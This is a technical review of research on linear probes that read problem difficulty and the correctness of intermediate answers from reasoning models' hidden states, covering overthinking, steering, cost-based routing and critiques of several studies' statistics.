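# How reasoning models encode problem difficulty and answer correctness in their hidden states

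## Reasoning traces, hidden states and linear probes

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The additional text improves results in mathematics and programming, but it takes computing time to produce, and models often keep writing long after they have reached a correct answer. Several research groups have therefore examined the numbers that these models compute internally while reasoning. They fit simple classifiers, called probes, to these numbers to predict how hard a problem is, or whether an answer reached partway through the reasoning is correct. The predictions are often good, but it is less clear what they imply about how the model works, or whether they add anything to what a reader could learn from the model's text.

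### What a trace contains

A trace is the reasoning text that a model writes in one attempt at a problem. Many open models put markers at the start and end of the trace, then give the final answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each one partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem usually produce different traces.

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a 936-token response that DeepSeek-R1 gave when asked for the sum of 2 and 3. The response first counts two apples and three more to get five. A paragraph that starts with "Wait" repeats the count on fingers, and another moves along a number line from 2 to 5. Each of these fives is an intermediate answer, which is an answer stated in the trace before the reasoning ends. A prefix is the trace up to any point.

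Such re-checks are sometimes useful. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shows part of a trace in which Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, works on a geometry problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The model calculates the area of a quadrilateral as 624. It then starts a paragraph with "But" and writes that the problem gives this area as 288. It starts the next paragraph with "Wait" and looks for the mistake in the coordinates or the formula, and the trace ended in the right answer.

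To see how often such a check matters, Vitenko cut 1,000 other traces just before each paragraph of doubt and made the model answer immediately, which is called a forced answer. The forced answer was already correct before 42.6% of the doubting paragraphs, and in 97% of those cases the check left it unchanged. Before the remaining paragraphs it was still wrong, so the check had an error to correct, but the word "Wait" alone does not distinguish these cases from the others.

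### Overthinking

Overthinking is continued reasoning after the correct answer has appeared. Chen and colleagues first applied the idea to reasoning models in a study published in December 2024. Their best-known example is a response by QwQ-32B-Preview that contains 13 separate solutions to 2 + 3. The first correct one is complete after 39 of 901 tokens, or 4.3% of the text. On three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of the responses by QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 that reached a correct answer anywhere.

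In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of overthinking that this count combines. In verbose overthinking, the model keeps its correct answer but writes more than it needs to. In harmful overthinking, it reaches a correct answer but ends with a wrong one. To tell the two apart, they let a model finish its trace, cut the trace at every line break, and add a fixed sentence that announces an answer to the end of each prefix. They use a second model to extract the forced answer, then compare it with the true solution to find where the correct answer first became available.

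On AIME 2025, Qwen3 answered 58.3% of the questions correctly when it chose when to stop, with traces averaging 372.5 steps. Stopping at the first correct prefix would have raised accuracy to 91.7%, after an average of 29.9 steps. A third of the attempts were harmful cases.

Nobody can use that stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. The 91.7% figure is also generous, because it includes every attempt in which at least one prefix yields the right answer. A model that wavers between several candidates gets full credit if it lands on the right one even once, and a trace of hundreds of steps offers many chances. Caldarella and colleagues reply that on benchmarks with images, the harmful cases were more common for free-form questions (24%) than for multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what blind guessing would produce. This rules out guessing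 among four options as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model alternates between two plausible results.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, deals with luck more directly by taking 16 forced answers at every cut and using the fraction correct as the accuracy of that prefix. It covers six open models and 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 traces per question. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 percentage points below that peak. Even these figures are somewhat too high, because the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to exceed the true maximum. With only four forced answers per cut, the same data gave 74.7% and 11.07 points,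 and the values were still falling at 16.

The two kinds of overthinking also vary by benchmark. On MATH500, a set of school competition problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 61.4% of the tokens came after the peak and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

Researchers can count surplus text without knowing the true answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its own final answer, right or wrong. None of this shows that every later token is useless. A model cannot look up the correct answer, so some checking is reasonable even when the result is already correct.

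A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), attributes much of the models' continued reasoning to a failure to recognise that they have reached a correct answer, or to validate intermediate conclusions reliably. Taken literally, this explanation implies that nothing inside the model distinguishes a correct intermediate answer from an incorrect one, and probes can test that implication.

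### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector at one layer for one token is called a hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B a hidden state has 2,048 numbers, and larger models have longer ones. The model uses the hidden state at the last layer to compute the probability of each possible next token. No single number in a hidden state has an obvious meaning, so researchers look for combinations of numbers that track something of interest.

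A linear probe is the simplest such combination. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state and one constant. With h for the hidden state, w for the weights and b for the constant, a probe for correctness computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function maps w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. For example, if a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and the probe has w = (1.2, 0.4, 0.3) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b = 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is about 0.57, so the probe gives the answer about a 57% chance of being correct. For a quantity on a scale, such as difficulty, researchers leave out the sigmoid and use w·h + b directly, which is ordinary linear regression.

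The weights come from labelled examples. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces into chunks wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new approach. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find the intermediate answer in each chunk and compare it with the true one. Each training example paired the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's final token with the label "correct" or "incorrect". They allowed the probes a small extra layer, but selected the purely linear version for many combinations of model and dataset.

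Training then adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which for each example is −log p if the answer was correct and −log(1 − p) if it was not. In the example above, the penalty would be about 0.55 for a correct answer and 0.85 for an incorrect one.

A probe needs to be tested on problems it was not trained on. With 2,048 weights, a linear function can usually fit any labelling of 500 examples perfectly, even a random one, so success on the training data means very little. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used five-fold cross-validation on 500 problems per dataset. They trained on four fifths of the problems, tested on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every problem had been tested once. When one problem supplies several examples, they should all go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising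 the problem.

### How to score a probe

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe here because the labels are imbalanced. Zhang and colleagues note that most of a strong model's intermediate answers are correct. If 80% are, a probe that always predicts "correct" is right 80% of the time.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

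AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration error measures how accurate the probabilities are, which matters to anyone who wants to stop the reasoning at, say, 90% confidence. It is the average gap between a probe's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, usually computed over groups of similar predictions. If a probe assigns 0.8 to ten answers of which seven are correct, the gap is 0.1. If it assigns 0.3 to ten others of which five are correct, the gap is 0.2, and the calibration error over all twenty is 0.15. If 80% of answers are correct, a probe that always outputs 0.8 has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives correct and incorrect answers the same score.

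Difficulty is a matter of degree, so researchers usually score predictions of it with the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. It ranges from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose four problems have the true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and the predicted ranks 1, 3, 2, 4. Without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a problem's two ranks and n is the number of problems. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. As an example of a weaker correlation, Guan and colleagues found a value of −0.33 between the share of surplus tokens and the loss in accuracy across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their study, which is a weak tendency for larger shares to go with smaller losses.

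### Decodable information and used information

A high probe score on unseen problems shows that a simple function can decode the label from the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues showed this for the correctness of intermediate answers. The model itself may not use this information, since a hidden state of several thousand numbers carries many by-products of the text, and later computation may ignore most of them.

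The only way to find out whether information in the hidden state affects the output is to change that information and see whether the output changes with it. The most common method is to add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the hidden states during generation. Lugoloobi and Russell used the weight vector w of a difficulty probe, since w is a direction in the space of hidden states. A random vector of the same length makes a good control, because any large enough disturbance will alter what a model writes.

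Information that a probe can decode from hidden states may not be useful for steering the model. Vitenko trained a probe to predict, at the end of a paragraph, whether a useful check is about to begin, meaning one that turns a wrong answer into a right one. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, but two attempts to steer the model to remove only the useless checks did not improve the balance between accuracy and length. The model may not use the information the probe picked up, or the two steering attempts may have been poorly constructed. A null result cannot distinguish between these explanations.

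Zhang and colleagues claim more than their experiment shows when they conclude that reasoning models encode correctness "yet fail to exploit it". They found that cutting off the reasoning at a high probe score saved tokens without reducing accuracy. The models therefore probably do not use this information efficiently when deciding when to stop, but they could still use it elsewhere, for instance to choose which of several intermediate answers to report.

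A successful probe also doesn't show that the information is missing from the visible text. When DeepSeek-R1 adds 2 and 3, it has written by the third method that it keeps getting 5, and a hidden state at that point will reflect those words. A probe that assigns a high probability there may have detected nothing that a reader would miss. In a strict sense, the information is never missing from the text, because the hidden state is a function of the preceding text and the model's fixed weights. In practice, measuring how much a predictor can recover without the hidden states requires a text baseline. This is a second predictor that gets only the words, or simple features such as the length of the trace and the number of times an answer has recurred. It must use the same problems and labels as the probe.

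Probing and steering both require access to a model's hidden states. Companies that offer models over the internet typically return text and sometimes token probabilities, but they don't let customers read or alter hidden states. Outside researchers therefore work with models with published weights, which they can run on their own machines. Zhang and colleagues used distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, along with QwQ-32B. Lugoloobi and Russell drew their 60 models from open families such as Qwen and Llama. The developers of closed models could run the same experiments on their own systems, but until they publish the results, any claim that the findings hold for those systems is an extrapolation.

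## Difficulty read from the prompt before reasoning starts

Before a model writes the first token of its trace, it computes hidden states for every token of the prompt. A probe on one of these states can estimate how hard the problem is. Because the model has not written any reasoning yet, the estimate cannot come from an answer already written in the trace. A developer could use the estimate to send easy problems to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one.

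### Hard for people and hard for a model

Human-rated difficulty usually comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each person i an ability θ and each problem j a difficulty b, and sets the probability that the person solves the problem to

P = sigmoid(θ_i − b_j).

A student with ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving one of difficulty 2. Fitting the formula to the answers of many students puts all the problems on one scale, even if no student attempted every problem.

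Model-specific difficulty is how often a particular model fails a problem under given settings. Researchers estimate it by having the model attempt the problem several times and counting the correct answers. The estimate is rough when there are few attempts. If the model solves a problem half the time, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five attempts and 7 with fifty.

Some datasets combine the two ideas by applying item response theory to the answers of many language models. Their ratings measure how hard a problem is for language models in general, which may differ from how hard it is for the model under study.

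### Human ratings in sixty models

Lugoloobi and Russell used problems from Easy2Hard-Bench (Ding et al., 2024), a collection with standardised difficulty ratings. They chose questions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) for school students, programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, and primary-school word problems from GSM8K. The AMC and Codeforces ratings come from human results, and the GSM8K ratings come from language models' results on a public leaderboard.

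They trained a separate probe for each layer and each of the last few prompt tokens. Most of these tokens belong to the chat format, which adds the same short text after every question to mark the start of the model's turn. The hidden states of this text still carry information from the question.

The best model for each dataset reached a rank correlation of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell used the same cross-validation folds to choose the best layer and token and to compute the score, so these figures are slightly too high.

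The AMC result depends little on the model, since even the lowest score was 0.82. Training a model to reason also made little difference. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.884, compared with 0.874 for an ordinary Llama chat model of the same size. For Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, the corresponding scores were 0.842 and 0.847.

To measure the effect of size, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between each model's correlation ρ and a perfect score:

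1 − ρ = C · N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.066 for Codeforces, 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K. At 0.045, a model ten times larger has a gap about 10% smaller, so a correlation of 0.84 would rise to about 0.856. The fit explained 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap on AMC and 12% on GSM8K, which leaves most of the differences between models to other causes.

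Lugoloobi and Russell conclude from the contrast between 0.88 and 0.58 that models encode human-rated difficulty better than ratings derived from language models. The comparison cannot support this, because the two sets of ratings cover different problems. AMC questions range from easy ones to ones that few contestants solve, while GSM8K's short arithmetic word problems are all fairly easy. A narrower range of difficulty lowers the correlation even when the predictions are equally precise. Suppose a probe's predictions equal the true difficulty plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the Pearson correlation is 0.89. If their standard deviation is only 0.7, it drops to 0.57. Differences in subject matter or in the precision of the ratings could also widen the gap.

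### Changes during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tested how probe performance changed during reinforcement learning, which here rewarded the model for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 8,890 problems from MATH, the larger dataset from which MATH500 is drawn, and trained new probes on the version saved after each step. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. The AMC probes stayed about as good or improved, especially in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes got worse in the early and middle layers, in places by half.

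Both accuracy and probe quality drift over training, so Lugoloobi and Russell removed the linear trend from each and compared what was left. Training steps with a better AMC probe tended to have higher accuracy (p < 0.001), while those with a better GSM8K probe had slightly lower accuracy (p = 0.022). They suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies human-rated difficulty, while ratings derived from models become misaligned as the model improves.

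One training run of one small model is weak evidence for this conclusion. Neighbouring versions of the model share nearly all their weights, so they are not independent observations and the p-values are too small. The GSM8K ratings also described the models on the leaderboard rather than the model in training, so we can infer little from a weaker GSM8K probe about whether the trained model encodes its own chances of success.

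### Both kinds of difficulty on the same problems

A fair comparison requires both labels for the same questions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) kept the human ratings of the AMC problems and added the success rates of three models. Two were Qwen2.5-Math models, which do not produce long traces, and the third was GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with low, medium and high effort settings. The Qwen models attempted each problem 50 times and GPT-OSS-20B five times. The researchers trained the probes on 640 problems and used another 160 to choose the layer, token and regularisation strength. They then tested the chosen probe once on 2,975 further problems, which avoids the selection bias of the earlier study.

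They also trained two baselines without hidden states. One used only the number of words in the question. The other used TF-IDF, which counts each word in the question and gives more weight to words that are rare in other questions. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the two Qwen models and the three effort levels of GPT-OSS-20B.

| Predictor | Human-rated difficulty | Model's own success rate |
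|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Question length | 0.15 | 0.19 to 0.30 |

The probes still predict human-rated difficulty better than they predict the model's own success rate, so different problem sets cannot fully explain the earlier contrast. Part of the remaining gap comes from coarse success-rate labels. GPT-OSS-20B had only five attempts per problem, so its success rate can take only six values, and at high effort many problems tie at 100%. This matters much less for the two Qwen models, which had 50 attempts per problem, but the correlation with success rate was still 0.64 for both, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for human ratings.

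For human ratings, a predictor that only counts words reaches 0.72 to 0.74, presumably because certain terms and topics appear mainly in harder questions. The linear probe scores 0.09 to 0.15 higher. For the model's own success rate, the probe's correlation is lower, but its lead over word counts is 0.15 to 0.19, so hidden states add more beyond word counts. Word counts are also a weak baseline, since 640 questions are too few to learn how most mathematical terms relate to each other.

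Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether the two labels measure different kinds of difficulty or the same difficulty with different precision. They compared how well the probe and the human rating predicted which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail, and the probe did better at all three effort levels. The probe must therefore contain information about this model's weaknesses that the human rating lacks. This is the study's best evidence that the model encodes how hard problems are for it in particular.

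They also report that the two kinds of difficulty diverge as reasoning effort rises. The correlation between the success-rate probe's predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. However, the probe's correlation with the success rates it was trained to predict fell by nearly the same proportion, from 0.58 to 0.40. A probe that gets worse at its own task will usually correlate less with other measures too, so the probe's lower accuracy could explain the entire apparent divergence.

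### Reasoning effort and probe quality

The study's main result for reasoning models is that the probes perform worse at higher reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B attempt each problem five times, took the most frequent answer, and trained probes to predict whether it would be correct. From low to high effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The researchers suggest that extended reasoning makes a model's success harder to predict from the prompt.

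The accuracy in each pair is for MATH alone, while the AUROC is the average over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, so the two figures cover different sets of problems. The results look different when each dataset is reported separately. The table also includes AMC, which was not part of the average, and results for an MLP, a small neural network with one hidden layer that can learn non-linear patterns.

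| Test set | Problems | Accuracy, low → high | Linear probe AUROC, low → high | MLP AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.823 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% → 83.7% | 0.793 → 0.691 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.858 |

The fall in the linear probe's average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64 is mostly noise from a very small sample. About four fifths of it comes from AIME 2025, where the model failed only two of the 30 problems at high effort. Two failures and 28 successes form 56 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.375 means that the probe ordered 21 of them correctly. Moving one failed problem from one end of the ranking to the other would change the AUROC by 0.5. On MATH, the largest test set, the probe did not get worse.

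The AMC result is much firmer because the model failed nearly 500 of the 2,975 test problems (about 16%) at high effort, and the AUROC still dropped from 0.793 to 0.691. GSM8K shows a similar drop with fewer failures. The probes do weaken on some problem sets, and there are several possible reasons.

One possible cause is that a better model gives the probe fewer failures to learn from. Assuming similar failure rates on the training problems, the AMC probe had about 250 failures in its training data at low effort and about 100 at high effort. For the AIME probe, which was trained on older AIME problems, the number fell from about 230 to 22. The MATH probe still had about 480 failures at high effort, which fits its stable score. But scarcity cannot be the only cause. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another reasoning model, had almost the same accuracy on MATH as GPT-OSS-20B at high effort (91.4%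 and 92.0%), so its probe had about as many failures in its training data. Yet that probe's AUROC was only 0.739, compared with 0.855 for the GPT-OSS-20B probe.

The labels may also become noisier. If a model solves a problem about half the time, whether most of its five attempts are correct is largely luck. More effort turns many consistent failures into successes, and the remaining failures could be mostly these borderline cases. No probe on the prompt can predict their labels, because the labels depend on random sampling that happens after the prompt is read.

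The results for human ratings also point to the labels. GPT-OSS-20B's effort level is set in the prompt, so the same weights process almost identical text at each level. The human ratings do not change with effort, and the probe's correlation with them stayed at 0.83 to 0.84, so the hidden states did not lose information about difficulty in general. The biggest change was in which problems the model failed.

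Lugoloobi and colleagues favour another explanation, that the hidden states still contain the information about success but no longer in a form a linear probe can read. They cite the MLP's average AUROC at high effort, which was 0.76 against 0.64 for the linear probe. The table shows that this advantage comes entirely from the same 30 AIME problems, where the MLP ordered 48 of the 56 pairs correctly. On MATH and GSM8K, the MLP did worse than the linear probe. On AMC, the paper gives the two probes identical scores to three decimals at every effort level, which suggests a copying error.

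The MLP also failed when the target was the success rate rather than a single verdict. At high effort, its rank correlation on AMC was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. The MLP may have overfitted, because its hidden layer of 256 units has several hundred thousand weights and there were only 640 training problems. A non-linear code is still possible, but these data contain no good evidence for one. Retraining the low-effort probe with fewer failures, and giving each problem many more attempts, would test the other two explanations directly.

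### Trace length and the two kinds of difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues also grouped the AMC problems by the length of GPT-OSS-20B's output and plotted each group's average human difficulty rating and model success rate. Longer outputs went with higher difficulty ratings and lower success rates, and both patterns became stronger at higher reasoning effort. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

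They conclude that output length reflects human-rated difficulty rather than the model's own likelihood of failure. The plots support a weaker claim, because length was related to both. Problems that are hard for students are more often hard for the model as well, so either relationship could partly explain the other. Separating them would require comparing problems with equal success rates but different human ratings, and problems with equal ratings but different success rates. Some problems also need long solutions even when the risk of error is low. A problem with many cases takes a long time to write out even for a solver who never makes a mistake, and students under time pressure will find it hard. Other researchers have predicted the length of a reasoning trace from the prompt and changed it by steering.

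### Routing by predicted success

A router decides which of several models should answer each problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues built one from the probes for five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three effort levels. For every problem, the router chooses the option i with the highest value of

p_i − λc_i,

where p_i is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, c_i is the average cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets the importance of cost. Suppose a cheap model has p = 0.90 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. With λ = 0.2 the values are 0.88 and 0.75, so the cheap model gets the problem. With λ = 0.02 they are 0.898 and 0.93, and the expensive one gets it.

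At a commercial provider's prices, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort reached 92.0% on MATH for $40.00. The router reached 92.1% for $12.56, about 69% less. The paper's claim that routing can cut costs by up to 70% comes from this result.

The saving is less impressive when compared with using GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort for every problem, which reached 91.4% accuracy for $11.78. That costs about 70% less than always using high effort and loses only 0.6 percentage points. The probes added 0.7 points for another 78 cents. A second experiment shows their value better. A probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B estimated that model's chance of solving each problem, and problems with an estimate below 60% went to GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. This matched the accuracy of always using GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and cost 17% less.

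On GSM8K, routing had no advantage over the best single model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone reached 94.5% accuracy for $0.43, while the router cost $0.47 for the same accuracy. On AIME 2025, the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort at about a third lower cost, but with only 30 problems, one more error would have lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points. The results with the best balance of accuracy and cost also came from trying many values of λ on the test problems. A user would have to fix λ in advance and might do somewhat worse.

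A router that perfectly predicted which models would succeed would score 95.7% on MATH for $6.44. The probe-based router falls far short of this, which Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute to the quality of the probes rather than the routing rule.

### Topic, uncertainty and attention heads

The success of word counts suggests that a difficulty probe could get much of its score by recognising a question's subject. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, using linear probes on the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the prompt. Their problems came from DeepMath, a collection of mostly advanced mathematics problems with difficulty labels that they describe as human annotations.

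The rank correlation with the labels was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after subtracting what other variables predict about them. They controlled for prompt length, topic, and the entropy of the first output token, a simple measure of uncertainty that is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The correlations fell to 0.10, 0.43 and 0.29, respectively.

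Lee and colleagues stress that the remaining correlations are all positive, but the size of the drop, from 0.82 to 0.29 in Llama, seems more important. Topic is the most likely reason. In Llama, entropy and prompt length correlated with difficulty at only 0.18 and 0.10, far too weakly to cause that drop on their own. Entropy matters more in Qwen, where it correlated with difficulty at 0.60, and at 0.37 after controlling for the probe.

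Topic can make a problem hard, so a probe can reasonably use it, but such a probe could fail to distinguish easy from hard problems within one subject. The probes were also tested, without further training, on MATH500, whose problems have five difficulty levels. Their predictions correlated with these levels at 0.47 for Qwen, 0.25 for the distilled DeepSeek model and 0.41 for Llama. Within the seven subjects of MATH500, the correlations averaged 0.49, 0.22 and 0.43, almost the same, so recognising these broad subjects cannot explain the result. Transfer was weakest for the distilled model, the only reasoning model of the three. Its average prediction rose from 3.26 for the easiest level to only 3.85 for the hardest, compared with 2.33 to 4.56 for Qwen.

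Lee and colleagues also tried to find which attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens, produce the difficulty estimate. In the last layer, they set the output of all heads but one to zero and measured what the remaining head contributed along the probe's direction. In Qwen, heads 10 to 13 responded more to easy problems, and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 responded more to hard ones. Llama had no clear pattern. In the distilled DeepSeek model, which has the same architecture as Qwen, heads 10 to 13 responded more to hard problems.

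They then multiplied the output of Qwen's "easy" heads by 0.1 and that of its "hard" heads by 2. The probe's average estimate for level 3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8, but they had used the same probe to choose the heads, so this rise was almost inevitable. A stricter experiment used separate problems and a newly trained probe, and compared the selected heads with random ones. In the distilled DeepSeek model, an intervention meant to make hard problems look easier lowered the new probe's estimate by 0.65, compared with 0.07 for random heads. In Qwen, it fell by 0.14 with the selected heads and by 0.37 with random heads.

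Lee and colleagues write that their control interventions had much weaker or opposite effects, but the Qwen numbers contradict this. The interventions also lengthened the output in some models and shortened it in others. The experiment offers some evidence for specialised heads in the distilled model, but none in the Qwen model that had originally shown the clearest pattern.

### Transfer to unfamiliar problems

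If a model's hidden states contained a general signal of how likely it is to succeed, a probe trained on one kind of problem should work on another. Cencerrado and colleagues tested this in *No Answer Needed* (2025) with a simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states separately for questions a model answered correctly and incorrectly, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then used a new question's position along this direction to predict whether the model would succeed. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, the method worked well on factual questions but reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

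Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that training a classifier directly, as they do, gives better results on reasoning tasks, but their own tests show that transfer remains a problem. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.74 on other MATH problems and 0.52 on GSM8K, which is barely above chance. For GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, the MATH probe did as well on GSM8K (0.69) as a probe trained on GSM8K, but the GSM8K probe scored 0.66 on MATH, far below the MATH probe's 0.86. Probes transferred much better for the small chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scoring 0.73 from MATH to GSM8K and 0.80 from GSM8K to MATH. Both benchmarks consist of school mathematics, so these results only show transfer between fairly similar tasks.

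Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, set a harder test by withholding entire types of task. They used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with eight kinds of question about formal planning problems and 130 questions of each kind. One kind asks which actions are possible in a given state, and another asks whether a fact can ever become true. From the answers of many language models, they estimated two difficulties for each question with a variant of item response theory:

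P = sigmoid(θ_1 − b_1) · sigmoid(θ_2 − b_2).

They interpret the first difficulty as how much a problem requires reasoning about single actions and their effects, and the second as how much it requires exploring everything that could happen. The formula multiplies the two factors, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first factor and a 20% chance on the second has an 18% chance overall.

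Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of two Qwen3.5 models to predict both difficulties. They trained each probe on seven kinds of question and tested it on the eighth. The mean squared error was 3.29 for the 9-billion-parameter model and 2.72 for the 27-billion-parameter model. A predictor that used only surface features of the planning problem, such as the number of possible actions, had an error of 3.81.

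They also compared the probes with a predictor that used only the kind of question, which had an error of 4.00. This baseline was tested on kinds of question that were not in its training data, so it can do little better than predict an average. The comparison does show that the probes transfer some information, since their errors were 18% and 32% lower than the baseline's.

Much of this information may concern surface features in the larger model. When Huang and colleagues removed from the hidden states everything that these features could predict linearly, the error for the larger model rose from 2.72 to 3.60, while the error for the smaller model rose only from 3.29 to 3.37. The larger model then had the higher error, which undermines their suggestion that larger models encode planning difficulty more explicitly.

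Other choices make the results look better than they should. Huang and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest error on the withheld tasks, which left no data for an independent test. They also do not say which token the hidden states came from. Because the models reasoned before answering, the probes may have used some of the reasoning text as well as the prompt. The difficulty values summarise the answers of a whole group of models, so the results cannot show whether either Qwen model encodes its own chance of success on a type of task the probe has never seen.

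## Correctness of intermediate answers read during reasoning

A probe on the prompt has to estimate the chance of success before the model starts reasoning. After that, the hidden states also reflect what the model has written, so a probe could assess one particular answer, even one the model later abandons. Zhang and colleagues built such probes in April 2025, and much of the later work either extends their result or disputes its interpretation.

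### Collecting and labelling the answers

The researchers ran six open reasoning models on GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of synthetic multiple-choice logic questions, using at most 1,000 training problems from each. They split the reasoning traces into chunks wherever one of seven words or phrases, such as "wait", appeared, and Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the answer in each chunk. If a chunk had no answer, they merged it with the nearest chunk that did. For the five distilled models, this gave about 4,200 to 9,000 labelled answers per training set.

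Because of the merging, the probe does not always read the hidden state right after an answer. If a model states a result and then spends a paragraph doubting it without giving a new one, the merged chunk can end after that paragraph, and the hidden state will reflect the doubt. The labels are also coarse, since an arithmetic slip and a misread question both count as "incorrect".

### The weighted loss and the search for a probe

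When most training answers are correct, a probe can achieve a low penalty by favouring "correct". Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty for correct answers by wα:

penalty = −wα · log p for a correct answer, and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one.

Here w is the number of incorrect training answers divided by the number of correct ones, and α is a setting they tuned. With 800 correct and 200 incorrect answers, w is 0.25, so at α = 1 both classes have the same total weight.

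This weighting distorts the probabilities because it multiplies the fitted odds by wα. At wα = 0.25, an answer with a true chance of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) gets odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. Setting α near 1/w cancels most of the distortion, and tuning mostly produced such values. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset with a published class balance, w ranges from 0.18 to 3.9, but wα only ranges from about 0.37 to 1.9. The final probes were therefore closer to unweighted ones than the formula alone would lead a reader to expect, which probably helped their calibration.

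The search covered 216 settings per probe, combining three learning rates, eight values of α, three regularisation strengths and three hidden-layer sizes (0, 16 or 32 units, where 0 means a linear probe). Zhang and colleagues ranked the settings by accuracy on validation data and chose the smallest probe among the top ten. The chosen probe was linear in 15 of 24 cases.

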